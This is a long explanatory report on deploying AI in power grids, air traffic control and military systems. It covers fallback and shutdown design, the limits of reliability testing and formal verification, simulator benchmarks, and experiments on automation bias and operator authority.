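An operator can acquire AI without choosing to, because vendors now build it into OT devices, for example to predict how grid frequency will move. Some of these devices need an internet connection to work. An industry account of factory automation in Internet Security Alliance (2026) describes AI being developed for industrial control systems themselves. The safeguards it lists include separation from those systems and mandatory human involvement in production decisions.

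CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to address AI in vendors' products through the purchase contract. The vendor should disclose what AI the product contains and where the model runs, and report any sign that the AI gives improper advice or takes inappropriate action. The operator should ask whether the device can work without the vendor's cloud, and decide whether the vendor may train models on the operator's data. The contract should also state when AI features can be turned on or off, and give the operator control over this.

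A buyer with a contractual right to disable an AI feature may still have trouble doing so in practice. The next software update might turn the feature back on, the switch might sit on the vendor's server, out of reach during a network outage, or another function might depend on the AI. A buyer can check for the last two problems by disconnecting a sample device from the internet, disabling the AI and seeing whether the device still measures, trips and reports. A utility that buys a dozen relays has less power to negotiate contract terms than one that buys 10,000, so small operators may have to accept what the vendor offers.

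### Checklists for the electric sector

Suhail Ahmad Rana, an independent researcher, set out a more detailed scheme in April 2026, the Adaptive AI Governance Framework for the Electric Sector (AAIGF-E). It has 111 controls in 11 risk domains, and divides the work into seven stages: govern, design, implement, assure, monitor, respond and recover. The framework adds to NERC CIP, the mandatory cyber security standards for North America's high-voltage grid, so a utility would keep its existing compliance work. Rana also maps the controls to four other frameworks for AI and industrial security.

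Rana argues for the framework on the grounds that no mandatory standard governs a model's integrity, attacks designed to fool models, the detection of drift, or the influence of AI output on operators. The last gap matters most for human authority, because security rules can protect the computer that displays a recommendation, but an operator who believes a bad recommendation can still use a valid login to open a breaker.

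The number of controls does not show how well they work. Rana, who also offers advisory services, invites organisations to take part in pilot assessments. A utility would need results from these pilots, including what the controls cost and which errors they caught, before treating the framework as proven.

EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, is leading a similar project called SAFERai.power. It will assess each use of AI by its consequences, autonomy and operating conditions, and provide templates for the evidence that vendors and utilities should produce. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026) also has users choose safeguards by analysing consequences. This seems a better starting point than a uniform list of safeguards, because a model that schedules tree trimming does not need the same controls as one that proposes switching.

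Zhang and Sun (2026), in *A-CPES*, consider a much more powerful agent that would decide what problem the grid's dispatch software should solve, then turn the answer into a sequence of switching orders. They want operators to rebuild the rules for authorisation and accountability before such an agent starts work, and they specify six governance modules for this. Rebuilding the rules first is sensible, because once a control room depends on the agent, refusing it a permission could interrupt the service.

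### Why the off-switch can cause an outage

Switching off an AI system that advises people removes only its advice. If SMART were switched off, the FAA's traffic managers would plan reroutes with the tools they had before September 2026. But if an AI system controls grid equipment, switching it off also stops actions that the grid still needs.

Suppose an AI on the 25,000 MVA grid from the earlier example runs batteries that are supplying 600 MW at the evening peak. If an operator cuts the AI's connection and every battery stops, the frequency starts falling at 0.15 Hz per second. A safer procedure leaves the batteries at their last output while other power stations take over at, say, 60 MW a minute. The handover takes ten minutes, and the batteries need 50 megawatt-hours of charge left to cover it.

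Designers have to decide what each device does when the AI stops sending commands. It can hold its last output, move to a preset value or follow a local controller. Holding the last output works for a few minutes, but a battery left charging just before the evening peak would add to demand when it is highest.

Stopping an AI agent may not stop its effects, because its orders may still be in the queue and other copies of it may be running. A thorough shutdown revokes the agent's credentials at the gateway, cancels pending orders and only then stops the software. The people doing this need controls that the agent has no permission to change.

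| AI system | If people withdraw it | What must be ready |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser on air routes | Delays may rise, but controllers still keep aircraft apart | Traffic managers with other planning tools |
| Adviser on overloaded lines | Operators plan without it | An up-to-date conventional grid model |
| Voltage controller | Voltage may drift within seconds | A conventional controller, already running |
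| Software that isolates hacked computers | An intruder may spread | Staff or simple rules that can cut connections |
| Automatic missile defence | The crew has seconds to fire or hold fire | A trained crew on watch |

Disconnecting a whole OT network carries the same danger. CISA and its partners warn that aggressive isolation can disrupt critical processes and lead to shutdowns or safety incidents. They recommend written plans for when to disconnect which systems and who has the authority to do it. They also recommend that each zone be able to run without outside networks as far as possible. In one of their examples, an operator finds an intruder in a safety network and shuts down, accepting a financial loss to avoid physical harm. That may suit a factory, but shutting down a national grid would itself cause harm.

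An attacker may want to trigger the fallback by using false readings to make a good AI controller appear to fail. Operators could then withdraw it and rely on a weaker backup. The test for reverting to the backup should therefore use some measurements that don't come from the AI's own sensors.

### Handing over without a jolt

A backup controller that has been idle can cause a disturbance when it takes charge. Many conventional controllers calculate their output like this:

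output = K × error + m

The backup controller's output is K × error + m, where the error is the gap between the target and the measurement, K is a fixed setting, and m is a running total built up from past errors. Suppose an AI is holding a hydroelectric station at 300 MW. The error is 40 MW, K is 0.5, and the idle backup still has an old m of 160 MW. The backup's output would be 0.5 × 40 + 160 = 180 MW, so it would command a drop of 120 MW at handover.

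The solution is for the backup, while on standby, to constantly reset m to the AI's output minus K × error. Here m becomes 280 MW, so the backup starts at the AI's level of 300 MW and adjusts from there. Engineers call this bumpless transfer.

If operators withdraw the AI because it has pushed the station to a dangerous output, bumpless transfer starts the backup from that same output. The backup should match the AI's output only if that output is within the safety envelope, and otherwise move to a safe value as fast as the equipment allows.

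In a fail-operational design, the conventional controller runs all the time, with its own sensors, power supply and software. The design also needs a way to decide when to switch to that controller. Comparing two controllers that disagree does not show which is wrong, but three can be compared by majority vote. Agreement among copies of one model is weak evidence that they are right, so a simple monitor that checks physical limits is usually a better way to decide.

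Once a backup system takes over, it may have no backup of its own, as happened at the Philadelphia air traffic facility in September 2026. Grid operators can respond by running with more reserve until the AI or another controller is available.

### How an unused fallback decays

A backup can break without anyone noticing, because nobody depends on it from day to day. Suppose it develops a hidden fault once every five years on average, a rate of 0.2 a year, and staff repair it whenever a test reveals one. If they test it at intervals of T years, the share of time it spends broken is roughly

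0.2 × T / 2

With yearly tests, the backup is out of order about 10% of the time. Monthly tests cut this to about 0.8%. After ten years without a test, the chance that it still works is only about 14%.

Some of the decay comes from neglect. For example, nobody adds a new power line to the old software, or a licence expires. CISA and its partners recommend regularly testing backup files on development systems and keeping licensed engineering software on site. They also recommend that operators review their incident response plans at least every quarter and test them at least once a year. By the formula, a yearly test may be too rare for a backup controller that has to take over within seconds.

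Staff also lose practice. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that they keep up their manual skills and learn to check an AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate voltage reading. A control room could run without its AI for one shift a month. If that shift is always a quiet Sunday night, it shows that staff know the procedure but not that they could manage a January evening, when demand is high. Manual work may also be far too slow for normal traffic, as NATS found in 2023 when its staff had to enter flight plans by hand.

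A fallback can become inadequate because the AI works well. Suppose conventional software can safely run a group of lines at 2,000 MW, and a better AI controller raises this to 2,300 MW. The utility then connects new customers and closes a local power station because it no longer seems necessary. If the AI fails at peak demand, the lines will be carrying 300 MW more than the conventional software can safely handle. If they are rated to carry that load for 20 minutes, operators have that long to find 300 MW elsewhere or cut customers off. To remain able to withdraw the AI, the utility has to keep 300 MW of local generation or agreed demand cuts in reserve and practise using them within that time.

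## Can testing or proof show that an AI component is reliable enough?

Testing can show that an AI component fails less than once in thousands of hours, and sometimes much less often. It cannot in practice show a failure rate as low as once in a billion hours, which civil aviation expects of its most critical equipment. A proof can cover every input in a chosen region, but only for a property that engineers can write down, and proofs get harder as the network or the region grows. Engineers who want AI in a critical system therefore usually have to give it a job where more frequent failures are acceptable, and rely on something simpler to prevent the worst outcomes.

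### How long a test has to last

Aviation's usual target for a catastrophic failure is a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why such a low rate is reasonable. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a one in ten chance of suffering the failure, and each aircraft has many systems that could fail. Air traffic control has had similar targets. An FAA modernisation programme of that period allowed one of its key computers to be unavailable for three seconds a year.

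Imagine that engineers run an AI controller for T hours in realistic conditions and see no failure. If failures arrive at random at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none is exp(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, they need a test so long that a system with that rate would pass it only 5% of the time:

exp(−λT) = 0.05, so λT = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and T ≈ 3 / λ

For a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the required test time T is about 3 billion hours if the system doesn't fail during the test, and about 4.7 billion hours if it fails once.

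| Rate to show (per hour) | Hours without failure | With one copy | With 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, made the same argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They calculated how long testers would wait for a first failure. For a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, the average wait is more than a million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000 at once.

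Littlewood and Strigini ask instead what a person should believe about a system that has run for T hours without failing. For someone who starts with no opinion about its reliability, the chance that it survives another t hours is T / (T + t). After 1,000 faultless hours, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and only about a 10% chance of lasting another year. Greater confidence requires other evidence, such as the developers' record, but such evidence is usually limited. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, the same kind of reasoning gives an 11/12 chance, or about 92%, that the next attempt will succeed.

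Fixing faults as they appear does not solve the problem, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first and the rest take longer and longer to find. In one command and control program, the testing time needed to reach a given average time between failures was 22 times that average after 40 failures and 70 times after 130.

This problem is worse for learned models, because retraining can change a model's behaviour on any input, including inputs it used to handle correctly. A utility that retrains a model every month collects at most about 720 hours of live running on each version. If the model doesn't fail in that time, the record supports a claim of less than one failure in 240 hours. Hours from earlier versions help only if engineers can argue that the new version behaves like the old ones.

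### When the AI can afford to fail more often

The billion-hour figure applies to catastrophic failures that nothing else would catch. An adviser such as SMART, the FAA's route-planning tool, has an easier target. Officials might decide that no more than one in 100 of its reroutes should be worse than leaving the flight alone. By the same arithmetic, they would need about 300 recommendations in a row that reviewers judge to be sound. SMART had helped reroute 180 flights by 10 November 2026. If reviewers had checked all of them and found no bad ones, the FAA could claim that fewer than one in 60 reroutes are bad.

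This counts only the advice SMART gives. Testers have to look separately for cases where a tool should have warned people but didn't.

Slow decisions are easier to test than fast ones. Butler and Finelli calculate that testing for their one-in-a-billion failure rate would take only 1.3 years if the system made one decision a day and each test took a tenth of a second. Software that plans tomorrow's switching on a grid is closer to this case than a voltage controller is. But Butler and Finelli warn that slower systems usually need longer for each calculation, and that testers must also work out whether each answer was right.

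For a weapon, the natural measure is failures per engagement. Showing that a missile-defence system misidentifies fewer than one target in 1,000 takes about 3,000 representative engagements without an error. No navy could stage that many live firings, so most of the evidence would have to come from simulation or recorded radar tracks.

Engineers can also put a separate safety layer behind the AI, such as the runtime assurance described earlier. Multiplying the two failure rates gives the rate of joint failure only if the two fail independently, and Butler and Finelli show that testing can't establish independence at very low failure rates. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they were independent, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If shared mistakes made them fail together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would still probably show no joint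 failure. In the best-known experiment on the question, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

Bev Littlewood and John Rushby later worked out a safer calculation for a complex system backed up by a very simple one. They multiply the chance that the complex system fails by the chance that the simple one contains any fault. If an AI gives a dangerous command in one of every 1,000 difficult situations, and engineers are 99% sure that its safety layer has no faults, including wrong limits, the combined risk is at most one in 100,000. The 99% is a judgement, but engineers can support it with proofs about the safety layer, which is a small program. They could not do this for the AI.

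None of this sets a single limit on the reliability that engineers can demonstrate for all software. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's defence laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify it in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their own argument, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complain that people had credited them with a fixed numerical limit. What engineers can show depends on the system and on how much evidence they can realistically collect.

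### What a proof about a neural network covers

Testing checks a sample of a neural network's possible inputs, while formal verification covers every input within a specified region. The engineer specifies the region and a property the output should have, and the verifier proves that the output has that property throughout the region, finds an input for which it does not, or runs out of time.

A tiny example shows the method. Suppose a network estimates how heavily a power line is loaded, as a percentage of its limit, from a wind farm's output x, where x runs from 0 to 1:

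estimate = 60 + 50 × max(0, x − 0.2) − 30 × max(0, x − 0.6)

Each "max" is a neuron that stays at zero until its input becomes positive. Engineers want a proof that the estimate never exceeds 95%. The verifier first computes a quick bound by treating the two neurons separately. The first adds at most 40 and the second subtracts at least 0, so the estimate is at most 100, which is too loose a bound to prove the property. The verifier then splits the region at x = 0.6. Below that point, the second neuron is zero and the estimate is at most 80. Above it, the formula simplifies to 68 + 20x, which is at most 88. Both bounds are under 95, so the proof is complete.

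Splitting a network with 300 such neurons produces up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, so a verifier can succeed only by ruling out huge numbers of them at once.

The classic case of proving properties of neural networks is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its designers had a table of the best advice for each situation, but the table took up more than two gigabytes. They trained 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons, to imitate it in under three megabytes. Each network takes five measurements, including the distance to the other aircraft and both speeds, and scores five options ranging from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved several properties of these networks, including that the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a fixed limit when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Their tool also found an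 input for which one network violated another property, which random testing could easily have missed.

Power engineers have since adapted the method. Andreas Venzke and Spyros Chatzivasileiadis verified neural networks that classify a grid's state as safe or unsafe, on test grids of up to 162 nodes. With other colleagues, they then turned to networks that set power stations' output, on grids of up to 300 nodes, and calculated the worst breach of a grid limit that each could cause. These breaches were up to ten times as bad as the worst found by sampling, which is strong evidence that sampling alone can mislead engineers. The worst errors lay at the edges of the range of training data, and training on a wider range reduced them. By 2024 Chatzivasileiadis was working with another group on a faster algorithm, because the original did not scale well to large grids.

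The size of network that engineers can verify depends on the range of inputs the proof must cover. An international competition for verifiers in 2022 included an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, but the verifiers only had to check small changes to particular images. The ACAS Xu proofs covered wide ranges of distance, angle and speed, but for networks thousands of times smaller. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) still lists scaling these methods as a critical research need. Size is only part of the difficulty with a language model, because nobody has a formula for "every outage report that an engineer might write" or for "a faithful summary".

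Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match reality. In the example, the network's estimate never exceeds 95%, but the line's true loading could be 105% when the wind is strongest. The operators would then overload the line even though the proof was correct. The ACAS Xu proofs concern single pieces of advice, so they do not by themselves show that two aircraft following a series of them will avoid colliding.

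Verifiers can also be wrong. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard found inputs that violated properties a verifier had supposedly proved. The verifier had ignored rounding errors in computer arithmetic. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini regretted that nobody collected figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

### Agents on simulated grids

Most published tests of learned grid agents use Grid2Op, free software from the French transmission operator RTE. It simulates a grid in five-minute steps. An agent can switch lines, rearrange the connections inside a substation or change the output of power stations. It has to keep the grid running while demand changes and lines fail, and a blackout ends the run.

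RTE, the French transmission grid operator, has run a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. In the 2020 edition, an agent that did nothing scored 0 and the maximum was 100. A team from the Chinese company Baidu won both tracks. It scored about 59 on a grid of 36 substations where a simulated opponent cut lines, and about 26 on a grid of 118 substations with a changing mix of generation. A year later, RTE also required agents to warn a human operator before they lost control, and limited the number of warnings they could give. Early warning matters for human authority because an operator can take over in time only if the agent detects trouble early.

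Enrico Marchesini and colleagues used the same software for RL2Grid, a benchmark they published in 2025 after working with grid operators. The benchmark adds safety constraints and operators' rules of thumb. They tried standard learning methods on its tasks and concluded that real grids would need new methods.

These scores are useful for comparing agents but are weak evidence of reliability in a control room. An average of 59 cannot be converted into failures per hour. The simulator also calculates a steady state for each five-minute step, so an agent could do well on it without being tested on a voltage collapse like the Iberian one, which took about half a minute.

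### Project Bluebird

Air traffic researchers use a test closer to a professional examination. Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, tests AI agents on exercises from the five-month basic course that NATS gives its trainee controllers. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes two rounds of trials in 2025.

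Each agent controlled simulated traffic in a fictional block of airspace for three 30-minute runs, on exercises its developers had not seen. Instructors from the college watched and wrote reports, and a separate assessor decided the final grades. Trainees must be satisfactory in every area to pass. The trials left out radio communication and "human factors", such as how a trainee copes with mistakes.

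| Area | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with neighbouring sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

Hawk follows rules that its developers drew from interviews with controllers, and Falcon searches for the most efficient set of flight paths. Neither is a learned model. Bluebird's researchers have also built agents that learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning), but these did not take part in the two rounds.

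Falcon and Hawk both failed on safety, although Falcon never let two aircraft get closer than the minimum separation and the assessor's comments say that Hawk also maintained separation throughout. They failed because controllers have to *ensure* separation, meaning that the aircraft would stay apart even if the controller gave no further instructions. The assessor noted one unsafe instruction from Hawk and six failures to ensure separation. When a trainee climbs an aircraft towards another one and plans to stop it in time, the two can get too close if a pilot is slow to respond.

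Counting losses of separation would have missed this. The three runs lasted 90 minutes in total, and having no losses in that time supports only a claim of fewer than two an hour, which is too weak to be useful. The instructors learned much more from the same 90 minutes because they judged the agents' technique. When at least seven instructors graded each of 19 recorded runs, their scores agreed moderately, with an average correlation of 0.59. They were about as consistent on machines as on human trainees.

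Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*, describe Hawk as close to a passing grade. Hawk fell short in only one area, but that area was safety, and the course is only an early stage of a controller's training.

In a simpler test in 2024, Justas Andriuškevičius and Junzi Sun gave language-model agents 120 simulated conflicts involving up to four aircraft, and the best agent resolved all but one. Models have improved greatly since, but a test this small cannot establish that any model's failure rate is very low. One failure in 120 is compatible with a true failure rate of about 4%, and even a perfect score would rule out only rates above 2.5%.

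### Whether simulation can supply the missing hours

Bluebird's simulator is a "digital twin", a computer model that reproduces a real system from its data. It covers the high-level airspace run from the London Area Control Centre and draws on records of more than 20 million flights. It can simulate a single sector at 50 times real speed. At that rate, simulating 3 billion hours would take one computer about 6,800 years, but 10,000 computers could finish in about eight months.

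A well-funded project may now be able to reach the number that looked impossible in 1993. Littlewood and Strigini accepted in 2011 that cheap computing had changed this part of their argument. They added that other doubts then become the main concern, such as whether the simulated conditions are realistic and whether the program that checks the results can be trusted.

Both doubts apply here. Pepper and colleagues checked the twin against a week of real descents by Boeing 737-800s. Its average error in the rate of descent was 566 feet a minute, well below the 1,009 of the industry's standard model. But if an error of that size lasted one minute, it would amount to more than half of the 1,000 feet that controllers keep vertically between aircraft. The twin can allow for this error by generating many plausible descents for each aircraft, and their spread resembles that of real descents.

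Rare events are a bigger problem. Users still have to set up radio failures, cabin decompressions and airspace intrusions by hand. At a failure rate of one in a billion hours, such events may account for most of the risk, so 3 billion hours of ordinary traffic would not justify claiming that rate. Instructors also could not watch that many hours. A program would have to assess them, and it would need a rule for detecting the unsafe technique that the instructors spotted in Hawk.

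### Shadow operation

An AI in shadow operation receives live data and produces advice or commands, which are recorded but not carried out. Staff run the system as usual without seeing the AI's output, so it can't influence them. Afterwards, reviewers compare what the AI proposed with what staff did and what happened.

This works best for forecasts, because the meters soon record the actual value, regardless of what the staff did. After a few months the operator knows how the model performs on its own grid, with real gaps and mistakes in the data.

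Actions the AI would have taken are harder to judge, because nobody sees their results. If the AI would have turned an aircraft left and the controller turned it right, the recording shows only what happened after the right turn. Counting disagreements does not show whose choices were better. Reviewers can grade both choices without knowing which came from the AI, or engineers can simulate the action that was not taken.

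Bluebird's twin has a live data feed and could support this. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) lists live shadowing among the twin's planned capabilities. The twin can already let an agent control a simulated sector while traffic in the surrounding sectors follows real flight paths. But the surrounding traffic is a replay, so it can't react to the agent. If the agent hands over an aircraft ten minutes early, the real controller in the neighbouring sector will not have made room for it. The simulated sector resembles the real one less as the run goes on.

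A year of shadow operation in one control room provides 8,760 hours of testing. If the AI makes no serious errors in that time, the result supports a serious error rate below about three a year. Shadow operation is a good way to find ordinary faults before an AI has any authority, but a quiet year may not include the storms or major equipment failures that would test it most. Shadow operation also does not show how staff will respond once they can see the AI's advice.

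### Safety standards and the National Academies' report

The National Academies report, released on 22 October 2025, describes the state of knowledge at the end of 2024 on machine learning in physical systems, including power grids. It compares an image classifier that is right 97.0% of the time with a safety requirement of one error in a billion. The comparison is loose because the 97.0% is a share of images, whereas safety engineers usually state failure rates per hour. The figure also comes from a 2019 paper that counted an answer as right if the correct label was among the model's five best guesses. The gap is still enormous on any reasonable conversion.

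The report concludes that existing machine-learning methods cannot close this gap alone, and that engineers must design the whole system to detect and tolerate the model's errors. It calls for models that estimate their uncertainty accurately for each input and detect inputs outside what they have learned. Such a model could refer an unfamiliar storm pattern to a traffic manager. But engineers must also test how well it detects unfamiliar inputs, and the report concedes that they cannot do this fully before deployment.

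The report also finds that new standards are needed, and several are being developed. The main general standard for safety equipment is IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*. It sorts safety functions into four levels. For equipment that works continuously, the lowest level allows up to 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour and the highest allows fewer than 10⁻⁸. The 2010 edition mentions AI only as a way of correcting faults, and recommends against that use at the three higher levels.

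A third edition of IEC 61508 is nearly ready. The IEC registered final drafts of the hardware and software parts in May and June 2026, and The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

The new edition relies on work by a separate committee. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, covers AI used in a safety function, conventional safety functions for equipment controlled by AI, and AI used to design safety functions. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and check class I technology with existing safety standards. Class II needs extra methods, which engineers can identify. For class III, nobody has yet identified a sufficient set of methods.

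TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes methods but does not impose requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, will contain requirements, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from DIN, the German standards institute. The ISO/IEC project record shows that comments on a draft of TS 22440's third part, a collection of examples, closed in April 2026.

Drafts of the new IEC 61508 differ on which classes of AI it will cover. The draft general part that BSI, the British standards body, opened for comment covers class I, and class II if engineers also follow TS 22440. The draft software part on BSI's site also lists class III, which could well include large neural networks that engineers can neither verify nor explain. The final text will have to specify whether manufacturers can use the standard for such networks.

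Following a standard also does not by itself establish a failure rate. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini called it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 could not agree on what the practices recommended for a given safety integrity level show about the finished system. A manufacturer may follow every practice for the highest level and still have only a few thousand hours of evidence that its AI works.

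## Do the people supervising the AI have real authority?

People have real authority over an AI system when they have at least several minutes to act, know the current situation, have stayed in practice and can refuse its advice without risking their careers. When events last only seconds, people at the controls have very little authority, even if they are officially the decision-makers. Experiments with military personnel have found less blind trust in AI than many critics feared, but most of them used short, simple tasks without the long, quiet shifts that make supervision hard.

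### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation leaves people the hardest tasks and takes away the practice they need for them. Designers automate what they know how to and leave operators the rest, which usually means watching the automatic system and taking over when it can't handle a situation.

Taking over from the AI requires unusual skill, because something has probably gone wrong. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions. But after months of only watching, they have lost some of their feel for timing, and with enough time they may overshoot and swing back and forth as beginners do.

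Even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Requiring them to write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge also pointed out that even an attentive operator cannot check a computer's decisions as it makes them, because companies install the computer to decide faster and weigh more factors than a person can. At best the operator can judge whether the results look acceptable. If operators have to check the details, the computer must decide at a pace and by a method they can follow, even if another method works better, and few learned models meet that condition.

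The first people to supervise automated plants had often run them by hand, and Bainbridge worried that later generations would lack the skills they had gained. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators almost never intervene. Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants and gave few measurements, so later experiments are needed to show how large these effects are.

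### Four separate problems

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to overlook problems it doesn't flag. It can lead an operator to make an error of commission, such as opening a breaker because software wrongly recommended it, or an error of omission, such as overlooking a failing grid because no alarm has sounded, as happened in Ohio in 2003.

An operator can also lose situation awareness, meaning an up-to-date picture of what the system is doing and where it is heading. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture. An operator who suddenly has to help an AI has no such time to prepare.

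Skill decay is slower and seems to affect some skills more than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying was still fairly good, but they had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display. In medicine, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that after Polish clinics introduced AI for colonoscopies, doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the fall.

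Even an alert and skilled operator can fail if the AI hands over control too late. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, use the idea of a "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time the remedy needs to work. Suppose an overloaded line will trip in 20 minutes, and the power station that can relieve it needs 8 minutes to change its output. The last time to decide is then 12 minutes after the overload begins. If the AI tries its own remedies for 9 minutes before asking for help, the operator has 3 minutes to understand the problem and choose a solution.

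### What experiments have found

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds, a decision aid then suggested an answer, and participants could change theirs. The researchers randomly varied whether the aid was an AI or a human analyst, whether its description called it extensively tested, and whether its suggestion was right.

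Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI. But these rates include cases where changing the answer was the right thing to do. Participants also had good reason to listen to advice, because they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in the practice rounds, when guessing would give 2.5.

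Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with an AI, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. In the rounds where the AI was wrong, the rates were about 8% and 18% after adjusting for practice scores and knowledge of AI.

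This suggests that training may help, but the cadets were students taking a 12-minute survey for a little course credit, and the two groups were tested three years apart. In Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), Horowitz acknowledges that cadets' training is probably not representative of the military today.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make excessive distrust much more common than excessive trust. That figure is doubtful. They say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their total for the public, 1,592 rounds, is close to the number of all the easier rounds with AI advice. The total therefore seems to include rounds in which participants were already right, agreed with the AI and kept their answer.

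Better evidence of distrust comes from Israel. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of an AI targeting system. They were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI, especially if the expected harm to civilians was high. This difference disappeared when they were given more detail about the basis for a recommendation. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky says the team found no automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

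The result counts against the idea that soldiers automatically approve whatever a computer suggests, but reluctance to approve doesn't show good judgement. An officer who rejects one AI recommendation in five at random is more reluctant than one who approves them all, but no better at telling a fighter from a civilian. A reader commenting on *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) also wondered whether people behave differently when they know researchers are watching.

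Some of the most relevant evidence on air traffic control dates from 2005, when Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman reported simulator experiments in which experienced controllers used software that predicted conflicts between aircraft. When the software was reliable, it improved their performance and reduced their workload. When it failed to predict a conflict, controllers were worse at detecting it than they were without the software. None of the experiments described here involved grid operators.

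As an AI improves, people can get worse at catching its remaining errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Suppose an AI makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 decisions and its supervisor catches 30, so 20 get through. A better AI makes 10, but its supervisor trusts it more and catches only 3, so 7 get through. The system is safer, but the supervisor contributes much less to its safety.

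### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot, a US Army air defence system, has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army's research laboratory, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the Army adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where it can hit friendly aircraft. In a 1992 paper, Hawley had warned about using the automatic mode. But the Army was very confident in Patriot after the 1991 Gulf War, and it later reduced crews' experience and training.

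In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight for them. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), several safeguards had already failed. The Patriot computer's criteria for recognising such missiles were based on types from around the world, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's electronic identification system did not respond to the battery's signal, probably because of a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler identification system, but nobody had loaded its codes into the battery's equipment.

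The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had not focused on how to recognise false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they relied on a radio link through another battery and could not see the wider air picture. They fired on the Tornado and killed both men aboard. If they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. US Central Command found that the crew had followed procedures and had not been negligent, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

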